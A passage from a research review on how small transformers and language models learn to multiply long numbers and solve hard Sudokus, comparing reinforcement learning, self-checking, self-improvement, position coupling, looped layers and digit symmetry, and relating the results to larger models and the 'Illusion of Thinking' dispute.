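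### A language model that rejects more wrong answers

Zhao and colleagues trained Alibaba's pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four-digit numbers by five-digit numbers. One version learned by RL, a second by imitating solutions that included failed attempts, admissions of error and corrections, and a third by imitating solutions without them. The table shows the percentage of 100 test problems that each version solved at each size.

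| Training | 3 × 3 | 3 × 4 | 3 × 5 | 3 × 6 | 3 × 7 | 3 × 8 | 3 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 34 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Supervised, no corrections | 75 | 32 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Supervised, with corrections | 96 | 92 | 94 | 49 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| RL | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 | 72 | 53 | 34 |

The differences from 3 × 6 onwards are far too large to be due to the choice of 100 problems. To explain them, Zhao and colleagues describe the model as repeatedly writing an answer and then deciding whether to stop or try again. They estimate three probabilities from its output: that an answer is right (pₛ), that the model stops after a right answer (p_C), and that it tries again after a wrong one (p_W). The overall accuracy is then

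pₛp_C / [1 − pₛ(1 − p_C) − (1 − pₛ)p_W].

This is the retrying formula for a problem with a single step. Here pₛ is the step accuracy μ, p_C is 1 − e−, and p_W is 1 − e+. Substituting these gives

μ(1 − e−) / [1 − μe− − (1 − μ)(1 − e+)] = μ(1 − e−) / [μ(1 − e−) + (1 − μ)e+].

The two studies can therefore be compared directly, although one treats a whole answer as a step.

In the RL model, p_C stayed close to 1 and p_W between about 40% and 60% even on the longest products, while pₛ fell from about 80% to below 20%. In the supervised model with corrections, p_W fell towards zero on the larger sizes, so the model usually kept its first answer even when it was wrong. Zhao and colleagues conclude that RL generalised better mainly because it improved the decision to stop or try again.

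The paper's formula suggests that better first answers mattered more than better decisions about which answers to reject. At 3 × 7, the supervised model solved 4% of problems. Retrying doesn't lower accuracy as long as e+ and e− add up to less than 1, so its first answers were right at most about 4% of the time. If it had rejected half of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, as the RL model roughly did, it would have solved only about 8%. For the RL model to reach 72% at that rejection rate, about 56% of its first answers must have been right. Better decisions account for about 16 of the 68 points between the two models, and better first answers for the rest. This is approximate because the accuracy scores include solutions that exceeded the length limit, while the estimates of the three probabilities leave them out.

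### Why the conclusions differ

The RL model of Zhao and colleagues accepted about half of its wrong answers and almost never rejected a right one. After RL, the 4M multiplication networks of Yu and colleagues accepted 24% to 56% of wrong steps on hard problems and rejected 2% to 5% of correct ones. Both studies thus ended with lenient checkers and differ mainly in their starting points. Zhao and colleagues compared RL with a supervised model that rejected almost nothing on long products, so RL seemed to improve checking. The networks of Yu and colleagues had already learned to check before RL, when they accepted only 2% to 3% of wrong steps, so RL seemed to weaken their checking.

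Zhao and colleagues also offer a theory of why RL changes decisions in particular. RL usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and this penalty adds up over tokens. A written solution may have hundreds of tokens, while the decision to stop or try again counts as one. The penalty therefore keeps the solutions close to the starting model but leaves the decisions freer to change. The theory fits the large shift in the small networks' verdicts, but it doesn't imply that the verdicts improve.

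The starting point doesn't explain why RL helped on longer products in one study and not in the other. Pretraining is a plausible reason. A pretrained model has seen numbers of many lengths and examples of people correcting themselves, and RL may mainly make such existing abilities more reliable. Sudoku experiments with pretrained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters support this. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), RL alone failed, and the reward stayed at 0.1, the amount a model earned for putting its answer in the right format. When the models first imitated solutions that backtracked five times, RL brought the 3B model to 28.9% and the 7B model to 32.1%. With solutions that never backtracked, they reached 14.4% and 11.8%. The 3B model scored zero after examples with one or ten backtracks, so these results are sensitive to the details of training.

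Small networks without pretraining can also learn better search through RL. Qin and colleagues trained a 17-million-parameter transformer to imitate a search program for CountDown that solved 57% of puzzles. After GRPO on the same training problems, the network solved nearly 70% and often searched differently from the program. But a dead end in CountDown is easy to recognise because the final number isn't the target, so the gain may come from choosing better moves rather than better checking. Qin and colleagues did not measure checking errors separately.

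Model size may matter as well. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen models to solve mathematics problems by RL and then tested how well they judged solutions written by another model. The 1.5B model's score hardly changed, from 45.6% to 46.0%. The 3B model fell from 59.8% to 55.2%, and the 7B model, which Zhao and colleagues also used, rose from 64.5% to 68.8%. This is weak evidence for an effect of size, since only three sizes were tested and they show no steady trend. Rewarding the models for correct judgements raised the scores at every size, to 62.3%, 65.7% and 69.5%. However, according to *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), models whose own verdicts serve as their reward drift towards approving too much unless the training includes a safeguard.

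The tests also differ. Multiplying a three-digit number by a nine-digit number takes only three partial products, so it may be easier than many of the out-of-distribution problems of Yu and colleagues, in which both factors can be long. The language model can also use hundreds of tokens to recalculate an answer before giving a verdict, whereas the small networks must classify a step with a single label or a fixed series of labels. Checking by recalculation may generalize better to longer numbers.

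Training a small network on the products that Zhao and colleagues used, and testing it on the same larger sizes, would show how much the type of test matters. Repeating the experiment with a pretrained model of similar size would isolate the effect of pretraining. Both experiments should start from a checker trained on labelled mistakes, and both should judge the same fixed set of right and wrong steps before and after RL, so that changes in the model's own mistakes don't affect the comparison. Researchers would also need to record each verdict and its probability. Raising or lowering the original checker's threshold for rejection gives a curve of possible trade-offs between e+ and e−. If the checker after RL lies on that curve, RL has only made it more lenient, and if it has lower error rates than any point on the curve, its judgement has improved. Each condition needs several training runs.

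## What helps small models on problems harder than their training problems

The small networks of Yu and colleagues did not get far beyond their training range with either checking or reinforcement learning. Other researchers have got small networks much further by changing the training data, the position information, the number of times a network applies its layers, or the symmetries built into it. These methods differ in how much a person has to know about the task in advance.

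### Training on the network's own answers

A trained network can often solve problems slightly harder than any it has seen. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Cai and colleagues (2025) use this to train a 14-million-parameter transformer on increasingly hard problems. They start with correct solutions up to a certain difficulty. The network then answers slightly harder problems, and they continue training it with those answers added to the data as if they were correct. Each round slightly raises the difficulty the network can handle, although beyond the initial range it trains only on its own answers.

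With all numbers written last digit first, a network that had trained on sums of up to 16 digits was nearly perfect at 100 digits. With numbers in the usual order, accuracy collapsed after a few rounds. The wrong answers were often too short because the network had left out digits, so Lee and colleagues discarded answers much shorter than the longest in the same batch, which they could do without needing to know the correct answers. With this filter, a network trained on sums of up to 10 digits kept its accuracy above 98% on sums of up to 70 digits.

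Multiplication needed a stronger filter. The network wrote out its steps and was first trained on products of two numbers of up to five digits. Without filtering, it got only 13.7% of 6 × 6-digit products right after seven rounds. Lee and colleagues then trained five networks from different random starting values and kept an answer only if at least four of them agreed. On 5 × 6-digit products, the networks were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. But the vote must have discarded more than half of the problems, because at an average accuracy of 31%, at most 39% of them can have four or more right answers.

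Combining the vote with the length filter gave near-perfect accuracy up to 9 × 9 digits after 31 rounds. A faster schedule reached 10 × 10 digits in 19 rounds, but it used test accuracy to decide which sizes to add next. Measuring test accuracy requires correct answers, which the method is meant to do without.

The same approach worked for finding the shortest path through a maze. The networks trained on paths of up to 9 moves and solved paths of up to 30 moves when three networks had to agree on each answer. Lee and colleagues also tried checking the answers with a program. Checking every move worked about as well as requiring agreement, while checking only that the path ended in the right place helped much less.

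Without good filtering, errors build up, because wrong answers in one round make the next round's answers worse. Lee and colleagues inserted artificial errors into the training data for addition to find out how many the network tolerates. The errors did little harm up to a threshold, but beyond it accuracy on longer sums fell sharply. Missing digits and digits off by one, which resemble the network's own mistakes, did more harm than random numbers. The network tolerated more errors after 20 rounds than after 5.

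This method requires a model that can already solve some problems harder than its training problems, and a way to rank problems by difficulty. Networks that multiply without written steps do poorly on numbers longer than those they trained on, so their answers are useless as training data.

### Assembling answers from smaller problems

A small network's answer to a hard problem may be less reliable than one assembled from its answers to easier problems. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses assembled answers as better training data. For 1133 + 2244, the network adds 11 + 22 and 33 + 44, and a program joins the results into 3377. Starting from sums of 3 to 7 digits, a network of 14.2 million parameters learned to add numbers of up to 23 digits in eight rounds.

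Training on the network's direct answers improved addition little or not at all under the same schedule, in contrast to Lee and colleagues' results. Shin and colleagues added two digits per round instead of one and started from a narrower range, so self-improvement may depend heavily on how quickly the problems get harder.

Joining partial answers can cause errors. Splitting 1160 + 2245 into 11 + 22 and 60 + 45 gives 33 and 105, which the program joins into 33105 instead of 3405. Shin and colleagues therefore discarded every problem with a carry between the two parts. The network could still solve such problems afterwards, possibly because it had seen carries within the parts.

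In another task, the network had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The joined training examples, even when all were correct, never contained a run longer than those in their parts. When a run crossed the join and was three symbols longer than any run in either part, accuracy was close to zero, with or without filtering.

The model also has to solve each part of a problem reliably. In a maze made of connected rooms, a network that solved 99.4% of single rooms ended with an average accuracy of 80.9% on mazes of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that solved 79.9% of single rooms ended with 19.4%. Errors compound across rooms as they do across steps. If every room is equally hard, a 13-room answer assembled from the stronger network's routes is right 92% of the time, compared with 5% for the weaker one.

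Even imperfect training data of this kind can prepare a network for RL. Shin and colleagues found that it helped most on tasks where a network exploring on its own rarely finds a right answer and so rarely earns a reward.

### Aligning digits of equal place value

Transformers usually number tokens from left to right. In sums longer than those in training, the two units digits are further apart, and some tokens have position numbers that the network has never used. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) instead gives the same position number to digits with the same place value. The sum 653 + 49 is written as 653 + 049 = 2070, padded with zeros and with the answer reversed. The units digits (3, 9 and the 2 in the answer) might all get position 8, the tens digits 7 and the hundreds digits 6. The starting number varies at random during training so that the network practises with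 every position number it may need later.

A one-layer transformer with four attention heads could then add numbers about seven times the training length. The lengths below are the longest at which it got more than 95% of sums exactly right (median over several runs).

| Longest sums in training | Longest sums solved |
|---|---|
| 10 digits | 70 digits |
| 20 digits | 135 digits |
| 30 digits | 200 digits |

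The tests stopped at 200 digits, so the last result may understate what the network can do. A six-layer network did slightly worse. Cho and colleagues suspect that larger networks more easily learn shortcuts that work only on the training lengths.

Multiplication is harder to align because every digit of one factor is multiplied by every digit of the other. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, solved this with written steps and three position numbers per token. For 37 × 925, the network writes the partial products 185, 74 and 333, then the running sums 185, 925 and 34,225, with the last digit of each number first. One position number matches digits with the first factor, another identifies the partial product, and the third gives the place value in the final sum.

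Networks trained on factors of up to 10 digits could multiply a 20-digit number by a 15-digit one, with a median accuracy of at least 78.55% for sizes up to that. Networks that used the same written steps but handled positions in either of two other ways reached about 12 × 12 digits. Without written steps, none of the networks learned to multiply, even at the sizes they were trained on.

Written steps limit how many digits a network has to attend to, and position numbers help it find them. To add ten numbers at once, the network has to attend to ten input digits for each digit of the answer. If it writes running sums, it needs only one digit from the previous sum and one from the next number. Attention patterns in trained networks matched this description.

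Yu and colleagues' networks also wrote running sums, but they had to learn which digits belong together, which may partly explain why they did so poorly on nine- and ten-digit factors. But Cho and colleagues' networks were also larger, with about 63 million parameters. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only where the structure of the task is well understood, and that they designed the steps and position numbers largely by intuition.

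### Running the same layers for more rounds

A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, as HRM and TRM do, so it can spend more computation on a harder problem. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, examines when the extra rounds help. If x₀ is the problem and xₜ the network's internal state after t rounds, then

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, x₀).

A network can run for any number of rounds without spoiling its answer if it reaches a fixed point, a state that another round leaves unchanged, and if small deviations from that state shrink in each round. Each round multiplies the slowest-shrinking deviation by a factor called the spectral radius, which has to be below 1. In the Sudoku networks that settled, it was between 0.89 and 0.97. At 0.96, 29% of such a deviation remains after 30 rounds, the most that Labovich used in training, and 2% after 100 rounds.

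Recall and outer normalisation are two design choices that matter for stability. With recall, the network receives the original problem again in every round. Labovich proves that without recall, almost every network has only isolated fixed points that do not depend on the problem, so the problem can only influence which fixed point the network reaches. Outer normalisation rescales the state at the end of each round, which helps keep the spectral radius low. Removing it from one trained Sudoku network raised the spectral radius from 0.96 to 5.59.

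Labovich trained single-layer networks of 1.0 to 1.4 million parameters on three tasks and ran them for 500 rounds in testing:

- In Sudoku, the test puzzles were the hardest 20% of Sudoku-Extreme, for which the tdoku solver had to take back more than 38 guesses. The training puzzles needed fewer.
- In chess, the network had to find the best move. The training puzzles had ratings below 1600 and the test puzzles had ratings of 1600 to 2000.
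- In prefix sums, the network had to say for each place in a binary string whether the number of 1s up to that point is odd. The strings had 32 bits in training and 512 in testing.

The table shows the percentage of harder problems that each type of network solved, using its best settings and averaging over ten runs.

| Network | Sudoku | Chess | Prefix sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, recall and outer normalisation | 34.7 | 41.3 | 99.9 |
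| Looped, recall only | 21.3 | 36.8 | 95.6 |
| Looped, no recall | 8.5 | 17.2 | 0 |
| 15 separate layers | 0.2 | 40.5 | not compared |

Prefix sums give the clearest evidence that extra rounds can help a model solve problems harder than those it trained on. Each position could only look at a window of five positions, so information moved at most four places per round. The last of 512 bits depends on the first, and carrying information between them takes at least 128 rounds, more than four times as many as in training. In chess, looping gave no real advantage over a network with 15 separate layers.

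The best Sudoku network solved 57.8% of the easier puzzles but only 34.7% of the harder ones. Tripling the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters, cut its score on the harder puzzles to 7.4%. The scores are somewhat optimistic because Labovich picked the best settings by accuracy on the harder problems.

Stability doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The most accurate Sudoku design became stable on only two of the five puzzles that Labovich examined in detail, while a less accurate one became stable on all five. Labovich therefore treats the stability conditions as necessary but not sufficient.

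### Treating all Sudoku digits alike

HRM and TRM can't handle the extra symbols in a larger Sudoku grid because they learn a separate vector for each digit. Freinschlag and colleagues removed this limit by giving each pair of cell and digit its own position in the network's state. If the cell contains the digit, that position starts with a vector shared by all digits; otherwise it starts with zeros. Blank cells have their own marker. The network then applies attention between cells for the same digit and between digits for the same cell.

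The network treats all digits the same way, so exchanging the 3s and 7s in a puzzle exchanges them in its answer and changes nothing else. Adding places for the new digits lets it accept a larger grid. This design needs about nine times as much computation and memory for attention on an ordinary Sudoku.

Freinschlag and colleagues trained a network of 2 million parameters only on 9 × 9 puzzles. It solved 93.7% of the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles, compared with 71.9% for TRM and 63.5% for HRM in the same experiment. On other grid sizes, its results were mixed:

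| Grid | Puzzles solved | Blank cells correct | Blank cells correct by random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 95.5% | 99.2% | 25% |
| 9 × 9 | 93.7% | 97.6% | 11% |
| 16 × 16 | 0% | 52.0% | 6% |
| 25 × 25 | 0% | 31.5% | 4% |

The paper's abstract describes this as generalising to larger grids, which is true only of single cells. The symmetry covers the new digits but not the new layout, because a 16 × 16 puzzle has 4 × 4 boxes and all the training boxes were 3 × 3. The boxes in the small puzzles were also new, but the network handled those well, so the larger number of cells and the longer chains of deduction probably matter too.

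Running the network for 128 steps instead of 16 raised the share of 9 × 9 puzzles it solved to 98.8%, while TRM rose to 79.8% and HRM to 68.2%.

### Practising the parts of a rule

In 2022, Nam and colleagues added simpler tasks to their network's Sudoku training. This taught the network to apply the hidden-single rule to rows and columns left out of the hidden-single problems, but not to digits left out of them.

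The failure on new digits depended on the format. The network went through the right cells but didn't look at the matching digit elsewhere in the row or column. It had learned to look at that digit in the simpler naked-single task, where the prompt was shorter and the digit appeared earlier in the sequence. Nam and colleagues added four lines to that task's answer and ten empty tokens to its prompt, which moved the digit to the same position as in the other tasks. The network then handled the missing digits almost perfectly, while adding the lines alone did not help. As in long addition, what the network had learned at one position didn't carry over to another.

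Shin and colleagues later tested a similar kind of transfer in programming. Their model had to write chains of text-processing commands, such as taking the first five lines of a file and then sorting them. It first learned every command separately, then trained on chains it had written itself, which used only some of the commands. It improved less on chains with commands it had practised only separately. Practising every part therefore helps, but it doesn't fully replace practice in combining them.

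### When written reasoning hurts on longer problems

Most successful methods for multiplication rely on written steps, but these can also make it harder for a model to solve problems longer than those in training. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, tested this on statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". They fine-tuned pretrained language models to decide whether a statement is true, either directly or after writing a proof, then tested them on statements with longer proofs than those in training.

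Whether writing proofs helped depended on how broad and deep the task was. Tong and colleagues call a task broad if it has many different problems of a given size, and deep if each problem takes many steps. Models that wrote proofs generally did better than models that answered directly on the two broad, shallower sets of statements. They did worse on the two narrow sets, by up to 50 points on the deepest one, which was about the principle that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must hold at least two. The models that wrote proofs misjudged fewer statements in that set, but they often failed to finish the proof and so gave no answer.

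A one-layer transformer showed a similar pattern on a simpler task. Given B separate chains of D symbols, the network had to decide whether one symbol leads to another. It trained on pairs close together and was tested on pairs further apart. Accuracy on the distant pairs fell in proportion to 1/B² with direct answers, but stayed high with written steps however many chains there were. But quadrupling the network's width let it learn chains four times as long with direct answers and only twice as long with written steps. Tong and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the longer text, which makes the relevant symbol harder to pick out.

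By this measure, multiplication and Sudoku are very broad, since both have an enormous number of problems of any size. Written steps should therefore help, but they can become too long. Valle and Reid found that written steps lowered accuracy on bracket puzzles that needed many more steps than any in training. The evidence from logic is also limited, because it comes from much larger, pretrained models and from questions with only two possible answers.

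Shortening what the network reads at each step avoids part of the problem. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports Sudoku experiments in which a model reasons in segments and carries a summary from one to the next. Its total reasoning was orders of magnitude longer in testing than in training, but each segment stayed about the same length. The paper acknowledges that this is easier than handling longer inputs, and errors can still build up across segments. The compact states of Yu and colleagues have the same advantage, though only in Sudoku.

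### How much each method supplies by hand

None of these methods gives the network correct answers to the harder problems, but all of them give it some knowledge of the task.

| Method | What researchers supply | What the network has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated layers | The positions of cells on a board, or a narrow attention window for prefix sums | The solving method |
| Digit symmetry | The fact that digits are interchangeable | The rules for rows, columns and boxes |
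| Self-improvement | Correct answers to easier problems, a ranking by difficulty and, for multiplication, written steps | How to extend the method to longer problems |
| Assembled answers | A way to split problems and join the results, and often a filter for bad joins | How to solve the whole problem directly |
| Mixed tasks | A division of the rule into simpler skills, with written steps | How to combine the skills |
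| Aligned positions with written steps | The full procedure and the digits that belong together | Operations on a few digits at a time |

In arithmetic, models given more knowledge of the task usually learn to solve longer problems with less training. Wei's local network for multiplication, which received every digit product in advance, is the extreme case. Self-improvement is a partial exception. It increased the length of addition problems a model could solve by a factor of six to seven, about as much as aligned positions did, without information about place value. But it took dozens of rounds of training, and writing numbers last digit first made the task considerably easier.

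The more specific the knowledge, the less of it carries over to other tasks. Sudoku has no place values, and symbols in a maze can't all be treated alike because a wall differs from an exit. Freinschlag and colleagues therefore had to give up the symmetry between symbols when they applied their network to mazes. Labovich used nearly the same looped network for Sudoku, chess and prefix sums, but it solved only about a third of the harder Sudokus.

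## What results from small models show about larger ones

Small networks trained on a single task can beat much larger language models at it. Yu and colleagues compared the best scores of their networks with those of three language models. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Problems | 1M | 4M | 16M | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 1–5 digits | 96.2 | 98.7 | 99.7 | 73.2 | 96.8 | 100 |
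| Multiplication, 6–8 digits | 52.7 | 77.0 | 81.1 | 32.6 | 77.0 | 97.2 |
| Multiplication, 9–10 digits | 3.7 | 5.8 | 9.4 | 18.6 | 61.4 | 96.4 |
| Sudoku, 9–35 blanks | 33.9 | 97.2 | 99.8 | 40.7 | 90.4 | 99.6 |
| Sudoku, 36–53 blanks | 0.4 | 58.1 | 72.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 52.8 |
| Sudoku, 54–62 blanks | 0 | 6.9 | 14.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 16M networks beat DeepSeek-R1 at multiplying factors of up to eight digits and beat all three language models on hard Sudokus. When the factors had nine or ten digits, o3-mini was ten times as accurate as the best small network.

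Yu and colleagues call the comparison "inherently unfair" because of the gap in resources and data. The small networks had learned from tens of thousands of worked solutions to exactly these problems, while the language models had no special training for them. During the test, a program also gave the small networks the current state at each step, threw out rejected steps and went back to earlier boards. The language models had to keep track of their own work.

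Each of the small networks' scores is also the best result among several networks and ways of checking. No single 16M network reached all the scores in its column. The network that got 81.1% of the six- to eight-digit products right got only 1.8% right with nine or ten digits. The 9.4% score came from a different network, before reinforcement learning.

### Multiplication by language models in 2026

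The language models in this comparison date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones multiply well, at least up to moderate lengths. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal online test, gave dozens of models the same seven multiplication problems five times each. According to a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, including those for 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. That product may well appear in their training text, because the digits of both factors run in order.

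The update calls this a major improvement over May 2025, when no model got the nine-digit product right. But it also reports that JavaScript had rounded the expected answer in the earlier run, so the test could have marked correct answers as wrong. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, since o3-mini had already solved 96.4% of nine- and ten-digit problems in the test by Yu and colleagues.

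Multiplying longer numbers remains difficult. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the most capable models available got more than half of the products right with factors of up to eight digits. The accuracy of smaller models collapsed at four digits, and every model failed at 15.

Models do much worse when they have to answer without written reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that without it, most models still solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications, but even frontier models cannot solve five-digit ones. Yet the much smaller GPT-2 Small learned to multiply nine-digit numbers without written steps when Deng and colleagues gradually removed those steps during training. The frontier models therefore probably fail more because of their training than their size.

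Running code removes the problem, since a line of Python multiplies numbers of any length exactly. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models on addition. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which usually wrote a short script when it could run code, was the only one whose accuracy didn't drop well below 100% as the numbers got longer. Most of the others already made noticeable errors at 20 digits.

### Hard Sudokus in 2026

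Language models made their largest recent gains on Sudoku-Extreme. In April 2026, Davis and colleagues gave 200 of its puzzles to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and none solved any. In October they gave 50 puzzles to newer models, allowing up to 100,000 output tokens and one hour per puzzle.

| Model, October 2026 | Solved | Output tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
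| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | 28,336 | $1.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 50,794 | $1.02 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 18,797 | $0.19 |

With 50 puzzles, each score has a margin of error of about 14 points. The scores may also understate what the models can do. Claude Opus 5.5 ran out of tokens on 14 of the 23 puzzles it failed, and technical errors at the provider caused 6 of GPT-6 Astra's 16 failures and 11 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 28. Most wrong answers broke a row, column or box rule, so a simple check would have caught them.

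Davis and colleagues' specialised 800,000-parameter network solves nearly all of these puzzles in about 0.04 seconds each on one GPU. However, it can do nothing else, and the language models received only a short description of the task.

Earlier tests gave much lower scores, partly because they used older models. Karasawa and Ichikawa (2026), in *HRMモデルの Sudoku-Benchへの適用* ("Applying the HRM model to Sudoku-Bench"), tested Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 handmade puzzles with ordinary rules. The models solved 0% to 4% of them. HRM, the 27-million-parameter network described earlier, solved 98%, although it solves only 55% of Sudoku-Extreme. The language models could write at most 8,192 tokens per reply, far less than the newer models used in October, but removing this limit for Gemini raised its score only from 0% to 2%.

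Help from an outside program improves the results. In *MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 22.5% of Sudokus presented as images when it was told only whether its board was valid, and 36.5% with feedback from a constraint solver. Karasawa and Ichikawa note that a model that can run code can solve a Sudoku outright by writing or calling an ordinary solver.

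### What one small network can prove

Bai and colleagues' two-layer transformer multiplies four-digit numbers without writing any steps, so two layers are enough for that calculation. With the right weights, a larger transformer of the same design could do it too, because its extra layers can pass their input along unchanged. The result does not show whether training would lead the larger model to learn the calculation.

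A small network's success proves only that a network can do what that one did. Freinschlag and colleagues trained a network only on 9 × 9 Sudokus, and it could apply the rules to 4 × 4 grids but solved no puzzles larger than 9 × 9. They suggest that puzzles like Sudoku can stand in for real problems such as planning, diagnosis and legal interpretation, but concede that the puzzles leave out uncertainty and social interaction. Their results don't test that suggestion, and networks that solve nearly every Sudoku can't do any of those tasks.

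Experiments with small networks can also show that something isn't necessary for a method to work. The networks of Yu and colleagues were not trained on ordinary language, yet most of them solved more problems when they checked their steps, so self-checking can help without language. Large models may still get part of the benefit from language, for example by writing out an explanation of what went wrong.

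Finally, experiments with small networks can rule out explanations for a failure. With standard training, Bai and colleagues' networks failed at multiplication whether they had two layers or 12, so having too few layers doesn't explain the failure. Architecture doesn't explain it either, although UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* suggests that a model needs an architecture that can store and retrieve intermediate results. The two-layer network that succeeded had the same architecture as one that failed and differed only in its training.

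Kasliwal's explanation of his own networks' errors has a similar weakness. The networks often got every partial product right but the total wrong, and he concludes that a six-layer transformer cannot add as many as nine numbers at once. Bai and colleagues' two-layer network, however, uses ten products of single digits to get the thousands digit of its answer. Kasliwal's networks had to add longer numbers, but depth alone is unlikely to be the obstacle.

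### Effect sizes and failures that may not last

The size of an effect in a small network doesn't reliably predict its size in a large one. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, learning to check raised the 1M network's accuracy on easy multiplication by 72 points, but the 16M network had almost no room to improve. An effect that can disappear when a network becomes 16 times as large can't be extrapolated to a model thousands of times larger.

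The paper is inconsistent about whether its findings apply to larger models. Its abstract says that adding self-checking helps step-by-step reasoning "regardless of scaling and natural language", although the networks had only 1 to 16 million parameters. Its closing discussion leaves open whether the findings carry over to language models.

A failure in a small network may also disappear with more parameters, pretraining or tools. Yu and colleagues' small networks failed on most nine- and ten-digit multiplications, but o3-mini solved nearly all of them, so the failure is not inherent to transformers. Because o3-mini is much larger, was trained on a vast amount of text and had extensive reinforcement learning, the comparison doesn't show which difference matters. Zhao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning helped a pretrained 7-billion-parameter model on longer multiplications than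 it had trained on, which suggests that pretraining plays a part.

More parameters and pretraining aren't always enough. Davis and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a pretrained language model about 1,000 times the size of their own network, on 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. The language model had to write the whole solution at once, without intermediate steps. They also trained separate copies on easier puzzles, made by blanking a few random cells of a finished board.

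| Blank cells | Answers correct | Puzzles solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 84.1% | 91.8% |
| 16 | 55.9% | 71.9% |
| 32 | 8.7% | 16.4% |
| Original puzzles (45–64) | 0% | 0% |

The paper's own network solved 96.5% of the original puzzles without training on rotated or relabelled variants, but it had the advantage of a search that can try many guesses. Language models that could write long chains of reasoning solved about half of the puzzles in October 2026, so the fine-tuned model's failure is better evidence about answering in one go than about language models in general.

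### Findings that recur in larger models

Some of the findings about checking also appear in larger models. Chen and colleagues found that models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters got better at solving mathematics problems after training only to judge answers. Qin and colleagues found that backtracking helped language models on Sudoku but not on an arithmetic puzzle, much as it helped the small networks only on Sudoku. These studies used different tasks and forms of checking, so they support the direction of the effects but not their size.

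The finding that reinforcement learning makes a checker more lenient is less certain. Chen and colleagues tested three language models and found no steady trend. Their tests measured overall skill at judging, so they don't show whether a model accepts more wrong steps and rejects fewer right ones.

The kinds of errors made in arithmetic transfer more clearly to larger models. In small networks, long chains of carries and misaligned digits are two main causes of failure on longer sums. *AI-rithmetic* found that mistakes with carries and misaligned digits together accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's addition errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's, and for more than half in every model tested. Matching errors don't prove that the internal causes match, but they make small networks more useful for studying those causes.

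### Pretraining language models on abstract data

The skills a network learns from abstract problems can also help it learn ordinary text. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained networks on sequences generated by simple programs before training them on normal data. The tasks included sorting symbols, removing duplicates, closing nested brackets and tracking the contents of a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed.

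They first tested the idea on two-layer transformers, with ten runs for each combination of abstract data and later task. The later tasks included multiplying two five-digit numbers, sorting, and finding an item in a long list. Different data helped with different tasks. For example, training on nested brackets raised accuracy at finding the item from 10% to 98%. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the abstract sequences, so the network had learned from the structure of the sequences, not just from how often each symbol occurred.

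The benefit also appeared in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, with abstract data making up only 0.1% to 0.3% of the training text. After this start, the models needed less ordinary data to predict text as well as models trained in the usual way:

- 55% as much for English web pages
- 67% as much for program code
- 86% as much for mathematics problems

Jiang and colleagues replaced the vectors that represent individual tokens before moving on to ordinary text, so the network kept only what its layers had learned. For code, the useful part was mostly in the attention layers, and for English it was mostly in the layers that process each position separately. The English result is surprising because other research links those layers to stored facts, and the abstract data contained none.

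This is direct evidence that abstract practice transfers to language within a single network, but it doesn't show that an explanation found in a small network also holds in a large one. The choice of data still had to be tested on each kind of text, since sorting, for example, helped with English but not with Java code. The largest models were far smaller than current commercial ones. The main measure was how well the models predicted text, although the gains persisted on later language and programming tasks.

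### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The same kind of experiment caused a public dispute when researchers at Apple applied it directly to large models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, on four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

- **Tower of Hanoi**: move a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
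- **Checker Jumping**: swap two rows of n checkers along a single line. This takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing**: take n pairs of people across a river in a small boat without leaving anyone with another pair's agent unless their own agent is there.
- **Blocks World**: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order.

A program checked every move, and each model made 25 attempts at each size. Models with long reasoning did no better on small puzzles than versions of the same models without it. They did better on medium-sized puzzles, but neither kind solved any of the largest ones. Near the size where accuracy reached zero, the reasoning models began to write less, although most were well below their output limit. Including the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current methods may face "fundamental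 barriers to generalizable reasoning".

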